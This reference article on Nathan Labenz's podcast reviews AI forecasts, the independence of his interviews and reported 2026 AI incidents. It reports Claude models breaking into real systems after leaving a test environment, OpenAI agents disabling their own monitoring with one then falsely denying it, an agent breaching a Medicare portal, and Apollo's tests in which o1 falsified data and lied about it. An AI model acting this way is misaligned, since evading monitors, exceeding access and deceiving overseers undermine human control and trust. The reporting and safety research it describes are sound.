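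Labenz thought GPT-5 had disappointed people partly because OpenAI had released so many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A fault at launch had also sent every question to the weaker of GPT-5's two versions. The first public GPT-4 could take in about 15 pages of text and struggled with high-school mathematics. By 2025, models could reason over dozens of papers at once, and several companies' models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

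Torenberg brought up an experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. Labenz accepted the result but thought people had read too much into it. The programmers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left the AI little to add, and most were new to the tools. METR had to remind some of them to show the AI the relevant file, which Labenz compared to a first-day lesson.

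He also made a testable prediction about the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's was about two hours. Labenz assumed that time horizons would double every four months, so he predicted they would reach two working days after one year and roughly two weeks after two.

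Thirteen months later, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Labenz's assumption gives about 19 hours for that date, so he was slightly too cautious. The comparison is imperfect because METR had added new and harder tasks.

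Two reanalyses of METR's data mostly support the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take on each task changes the doubling time by less than 10%, although the hours themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time, but this has not been tested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so some of the early growth was easier than it looked. The growth since Labenz's prediction is above that range.

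Newport's side has better evidence on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Labenz had told the students that developers could extend reinforcement learning to such work with detailed marking schemes, like the 49,000 criteria in OpenAI's medical benchmark. He expected this to work best where professionals agree on what a good answer is, which may be why models still find it difficult to design new research.

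AI has nevertheless begun to speed up AI research, the development Labenz told Torenberg he feared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the rate of progress at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, there is now little reason to think progress has stalled.

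### Can the companies control their systems?

Labenz's hopeful interview came before a series of failures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. Over the following months, several companies' models got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. The lawyer Katherine Forrest covered this in Paul, Weiss' *recursive self improvement and the road to superintelligence*.

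Anthropic disclosed four such cases between July and September. It had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

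OpenAI's disclosures in October are more worrying for defence in depth, because a safeguard that the model can switch off adds little to the others. In two cases, OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the system that monitored them, and one then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

These incidents fit Labenz's October 2025 forecast that AI would take on longer and longer tasks while new kinds of bad behaviour appeared, and that developers would reduce each kind without eliminating it. They fit less well with his later statement that alignment was going better than expected, at least for agents under pressure to finish a task.

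The evidence on whether the companies are reasonably responsible is mixed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one gained limited internet access. But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't refute Labenz's view that society can contain many small failures, but they do show that the safeguards were weaker, and sometimes less independent of each other, than his hopeful account requires.

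### Does rivalry with China rule out restraint?

Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global AI dominance and the United States does not. He argued that American companies should therefore develop AI as fast as they can. Sanok Dufallo described a more cautious version to Labenz as the default plan in Washington. The United States would extend its lead over China and then, when it was close to superintelligence, use that lead to slow down and make the technology safe.

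Labenz said he hated the idea. The American lead is only months, which he considers far too short to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. China could also respond before the United States had won. The factories that make most advanced chips are in Taiwan, close to China and easy to destroy. He often says that "the real aliens" are the AIs, not the Chinese, and he prefers to treat AI as the common danger.

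He would begin with contact between researchers, and has suggested a jointly controlled laboratory for the most sensitive work, modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. He opposes separating the two countries' technology because each side would know less about what the other had built. He is less settled on chips. In October 2025 he was somewhat sympathetic to selling China a less advanced Nvidia chip, and in the 2026 interview he said he might accept a ban on sales if Chinese companies could still rent computing power freely.

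These proposals could build trust, but they don't include a way for either government to check that the other has slowed down. Labenz and Shapira discussed treaties with monitoring and verification in 2025, and a lasting pause would probably need similar measures. Andreessen's approach doesn't require verification, but it depends on the companies keeping control of their systems while they race. After the incidents of 2026, that assumption is harder to defend than it was in 2023.

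## The interviews: who is asked, how, and how independently

Andreessen's firm owns the podcast's network and Anthropic advertises on the show, so it matters whom Labenz interviews and how hard he presses them. This reference's count covers 21 episode titles from the podcast's website: 11 listed in spring 2025, four listed in late spring 2026, and the six newest as of early November 2026.

| Kind of episode | Number | Guests |
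| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and interpretability researchers | 4 | Two interviews with staff of Goodfire; Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade; Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI |
| Policy and biosecurity | 3 | New York legislator Alex Bores; three RAND researchers; Joshua Monrad of Sentinel Bio |
| Founders and chief executives | 2 | Luma Labs; Fiverr |
| Researchers at large AI companies | 2 | Both from Google |
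| Other specialists | 4 | A biologist, a teacher, a security expert and a careers adviser |
| Cross-posts | 3 | Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research; Josh Clymer on AI takeover; scientists on Google's AI co-scientist |
| AI:AM highlights | 3 | Several in each |

Half of the 18 episodes that aren't AI:AM highlights are about safety or policy, counting the cross-posts with Shlegeris and Clymer. Regular listeners would be unlikely to miss these subjects, though, as Shapira complained, they might not learn how likely Labenz thinks a catastrophe is. Three of the six newest titles that The Cognitive Revolution listed in November were AI:AM highlights, so the feed now includes a different kind of programme alongside long interviews.

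The sample is small and gives only a rough idea of the range. It includes no current OpenAI employee, for example, although Ivy.fm lists a two-hour interview from February 2026 with Karan Singhal, who leads the company's health work. The median length of 11 episodes from December 2024 to June 2026, including the four interviews described below, is about 1 hour 54 minutes. Ivy.fm's average of 1 hour 37 minutes covers far more episodes, so it is a better guide to the whole run.

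Labenz usually opens with a written introduction that includes his own verdict. He asks long questions and often repeats a complicated answer in his own words, which gives the guest a chance to correct him. If the guest has made a product, Labenz tries it before the interview.

### Testing whether a model will deceive its users

Alexander Meinke works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In The Cognitive Revolution's December 2024 *Emergency Pod*, he explained Apollo's experiments on o1, which OpenAI had released about a day earlier.

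Scheming means that an AI pursues a goal its developers do not want while hiding its real aims or abilities. Meinke said that to scheme, a model needs a consistent goal, an understanding that people want something else and could stop it, and enough reasoning ability to conclude that deception would help. Apollo supplied the first two in the text it gave the model and tested for the third.

In one test, Apollo told o1 to make a company's supply chain ecologically sustainable. A user then asked it to read emails from suppliers, enter their offers in a data file and run a program that ranked them. The emails revealed that the company cared only about price and speed, and that someone would check the program for tampering. Sometimes o1 left the program alone but falsified the data. In Meinke's example, it recorded a sustainable supplier's price of $85,000 as $50,000. The resulting rankings favoured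 the assigned goal in 95% of cases. Apollo never saw such errors when the goal matched what the user wanted, so they were very unlikely to be accidents. When Apollo questioned o1 afterwards, it lied in over 85% of cases. Meinke also reported this figure in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*.

Labenz was surprised to learn that OpenAI had not let Apollo see o1's hidden reasoning. Apollo had worked around this by giving o1 a field labelled as working memory, in which it usually wrote a short reason for each action. Labenz asked Meinke for the best safety argument for hiding the reasoning from users. Meinke could not think of one, so Labenz invited OpenAI's staff onto the show to make one.

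Meinke, the guest, was more cautious than Labenz. When Labenz said that models were scheming, Meinke replied that Apollo had shown only that they could scheme. The tests were short, put the relevant facts in plain view, and made scheming the best way to reach the goal. Labenz still considered it virtually certain that o1 would scheme against some real users. Apollo had seen scheming in roughly 1 to 10% of cases. Labenz argued that even if the rate were 1,000 times lower in ordinary use, and OpenAI used a monitor that was 92% accurate, scheming would still affect hundreds or thousands of people a day.

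The arithmetic is right for a few hundred million daily users, but the factor of 1,000 was a guess. The 92% was the monitor's overall accuracy on a small set of OpenAI's own examples, not the share of scheming it would catch in practice.

Labenz concluded that governments should require safety tests before release. Labenz, who calls himself a scout, also asked Meinke when he himself should stop being an analyst and become an advocate. Meinke thought the field needed both analysts and advocates, and that Apollo's warnings would be more credible if it had never exaggerated.

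Later episodes followed up the research. In *Can We Stop AI Deception?* (2025), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, described a joint project with OpenAI that trained models to reason about written rules before acting. Scheming fell about 30-fold, but models were also becoming more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, with Apollo's Bronson Schoen, describes a model that reasoned it was obviously facing a disguised test of deception and then lied anyway.

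### Researchers and founders with a new method

In June 2026 The Cognitive Revolution released *Nested Learning*, a three-hour conversation with Ali Behrouz, a Cornell graduate student and Google researcher. Behrouz works on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. Updating a large model is expensive, and learning new skills can erase old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

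Behrouz's approach updates some parts of a model often and others rarely, so new information can enter the fast parts without disturbing older knowledge. In a separate "sleep" phase, the model takes in no outside data and trains on text it generates from what it has recently learned, which moves that knowledge into the slower parts.

Labenz pressed Behrouz on safety. Labenz co-authored a paper on emergent misalignment, which found that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated areas. A model that never stops learning might change in a similar way after its developer finishes testing it, and no company could repeat a hundred-page evaluation after every update. Behrouz had no concrete solution. He suggested filtering out bad information before it reaches the slower parts of the model, and mentioned one existing technique, but said it would not be very effective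 against a severe attack.

Labenz then asked whether a model that learned from all its users might pull so far ahead that it took the whole market. Behrouz answered that a world with several kinds of intelligence would be safer than a world with one. Labenz called this "a really great observation" and developed it at length. But Behrouz's answer didn't address the question, because he had not explained what would stop the leading model from pulling ahead.

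The length of the conversation did lead to a useful qualification. Near the end, Behrouz called nested learning a tool for finding a solution to continual learning, not the solution itself. This was more modest than Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which presented nested learning as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting.

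Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, the founders of Harmonic, made larger claims in the February 2026 episode *Mathematical Superintelligence*. Their system, Aristotle, reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. One part searches through possible steps, and another proposes intermediate results that might be worth proving. Many of these proposals are wrong, but the checker rejects any proof that depends on a false step.

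Labenz had given Harmonic's Aristotle some deliberately silly tasks. Asked to prove that two plus two equals four, it cited an existing theorem of that name. Asked to prove that "all is love", it replied that this was a philosophical statement. Tenev said the first version would have built a theory around the phrase and given a correct proof. I think this was the most revealing remark in the interview, because Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but not that the definitions mean what the user had in mind. Labenz had just said how perplexing he found the translation from a user's meaning to formal definitions, yet he went straight on to ask how Harmonic had trained the system.

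Labenz was more persistent about originality, and asked in several ways how a system trained on formal proofs could arrive at a new concept, as Einstein did. Achim replied that mathematicians could write Einstein's theory in a formal language, which shows that such a system could express a new idea but not whether it could find one. Achim had said earlier that he had not yet seen such a breakthrough.

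Achim also predicted that by 2030 AI would supply "theoretical explanations for everything, basically". He said there might be five theories that unify quantum mechanics and gravity, and physicists would need new experiments to choose between them. Labenz checked that he had understood and said it was about as grand a vision as he had heard, but did not ask for evidence. Achim had mentioned that Aristotle's users were solving problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 30 or 40 years. This supports bold forecasts about mathematics more than it supports forecasts about physics.

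Safety came up only in the last few minutes. Tenev was not very worried, because Aristotle could output only Lean files and could not send requests to other systems. Labenz agreed, and said that restricting what a system can do is one of his favourite safeguards.

### The owner's head of AI policy

In June 2025, about two months after a16z announced that it was buying Turpentine, Labenz interviewed Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy. In his introduction to the episode, *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, he mentioned the purchase and said that he alone chose the guests, topics and questions, and that nobody had pressed him to invite Perault or given him anything for doing so. As he usually does, he sent the questions in advance and let the guest request cuts. He said the edit had removed nothing meaningful.

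Perault argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. He said rules on development would burden start-ups and leave the most advanced work to a few large companies. Labenz replied that a fine comes too late if an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory and kills millions, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might similarly get out of control before its developer had released it. Perault answered that society gives biologists wide freedom because the same research helps to fight disease. He also doubted that publishing a safety plan would prevent many accidents. Labenz largely accepted this, but said such plans were meant to avoid "flying blind".

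Labenz then asked whether Perault would support making companies disclose what the models inside their labs can do. Perault said that many transparency proposals probably violate the First Amendment. He proposed a fact sheet for consumers instead, with details such as the date a model's training data ends. A fact sheet would not help with models that consumers can't use, which were Labenz's concern, but he moved on to another subject.

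Labenz and Perault discussed which companies the rules should cover. Several bills applied only to developers that spend at least $100 million on training. Labenz regularly asks guests which companies belong in the top tier, and he told Perault that nobody had ever named more than ten. Perault replied that, according to a technical colleague, "every model costs $100 million to build", so the threshold would not protect start-ups. In the same answer he worried about start-ups that build several models for $25 million each. The two statements contradict each other, but Labenz did not challenge either.

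These omissions helped Perault, but Labenz made similar ones with Harmonic and Behrouz, so they are weak evidence of deference to the owner. In his introduction, he also said he was "definitely more concerned" than Perault about secret research, and explained why.

### How the show handles disagreement

Labenz often interviews opponents in turn. Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, had come on the show that spring to defend the bill, which would require the largest developers to write and follow safety plans. Perault referred to that episode, and Labenz promised to take one of Perault's objections to the supporters of SB 813, a California bill that would protect AI companies from some lawsuits if they met approved standards. Perault feared that only large companies could afford to comply. Separate interviews give each side plenty of time, but the guests can't correct each other during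 the conversation.

The feed also includes episodes that bring together people with different views. Dean Ball, a policy writer wary of heavy regulation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears very rapid progress, discussed what developers should have to disclose. They disagree about how dangerous AI is likely to become, but both favour more transparency. Labenz told Perault that Kokotajlo expects companies to keep their best models secret for longer as they race each other, which would leave the public with a poor idea of what already exists.

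Emmett Shear, who founded the AI company Softmax, and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind differ over what alignment should mean. Shear thinks control is suitable for a tool, but that an AI more like a living being would have to care about people. Krier is more inclined to treat AI as a tool. In the debate Shapira hosted, Tegmark and Ball argued over whether governments should ban superintelligence until developers can show it is safe. Tegmark supports a ban, while Ball doubts that lawmakers could define superintelligence well enough to ban it without also stopping useful work.

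### Owner, sponsors and access

The Perault interview is fairly good evidence that a16z does not dictate what Labenz says. He argued against the firm's main policy position on a show that the firm's own network distributes, and he has also interviewed people who want much stricter rules. Listeners to the Harmonic and Behrouz episodes also hear in the closing announcement that Turpentine is now part of a16z.

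Sponsorship is harder to separate from the content, because Labenz reads advertisements himself and recommends products as a user. In a Claude advertisement during the Harmonic interview, he said that Claude had ranked first on 99% of days over the past couple of years in his personal test, which is to draft an introduction to the podcast from 50 earlier ones and the new transcript. He said Claude had also researched 20 possible guests for a live show and outlined questions for them. He rewrites its drafts, but a sponsor's product still helps to prepare a programme that covers the sponsor. He has still criticised Anthropic. Between the Harmonic and Behrouz episodes, which both carried Claude advertisements, he released the interview in which he noted that the company had dropped earlier commitments to pause.

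Some sponsors are also guests. An advertisement for Tasklet, which sells an AI agent, directs listeners to Labenz's full interview with its chief executive, Andrew Lee.

Labenz has disclosed at least one interest of his own. He told Tenev and Achim that he had been "a very small-scale early supporter" of Goodfire, which had just raised money at a valuation of over $1 billion. He probably meant that he had invested. Goodfire's staff have appeared on the podcast at least four times since it first interviewed the company's founders in 2024, including in the episodes *Mechanistic Interpretability* and *Don't Fight Backprop*. Labenz made the remark in passing while interviewing another company, so someone who listened only to the Goodfire episodes would not have heard it.

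Labenz may be friendly to guests partly because it helps him get interviews. He told Behrouz that he was "a huge fan", and guests who know the questions in advance and can request cuts have less to fear from an interview. The full transcripts help readers check his work, but they can't show what a guest asked him to remove. Their details can also be unreliable. The Behrouz transcript was generated automatically, carries a warning about possible errors in wording and speaker names, and misspells Behrouz's name.

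Labenz has criticised companies whose cooperation he needs. In the o1 episode, he said that OpenAI had no credible plan for solving the problem of scheming. The company's head of health AI still came on the show 14 months later.

In these four interviews, Labenz pressed hardest on whether people could control a system and least on whether it would achieve what its makers predicted. That fits his own priorities better than a16z's. The criticisms described earlier, from Shapira and a listener on Rephonic, were not about his independence.

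### Use by other organisations

People who work on AI policy use the show's material. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, has a contributor page, *Nathan Labenz*, that identifies him as the podcast's host. 80,000 Hours, which had already replayed his account of the GPT-4 red team, later released its own edit of his interview with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The original, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, covered export controls, AI deals in the Middle East and the use of AI in war. Three people at 80,000 Hours worked on the new version, *Inside the Biden admin’s AI Policy approach*. The organisation had advertised on the podcast, including in the o1 episode, so it already had a relationship with the show when it chose the interview.
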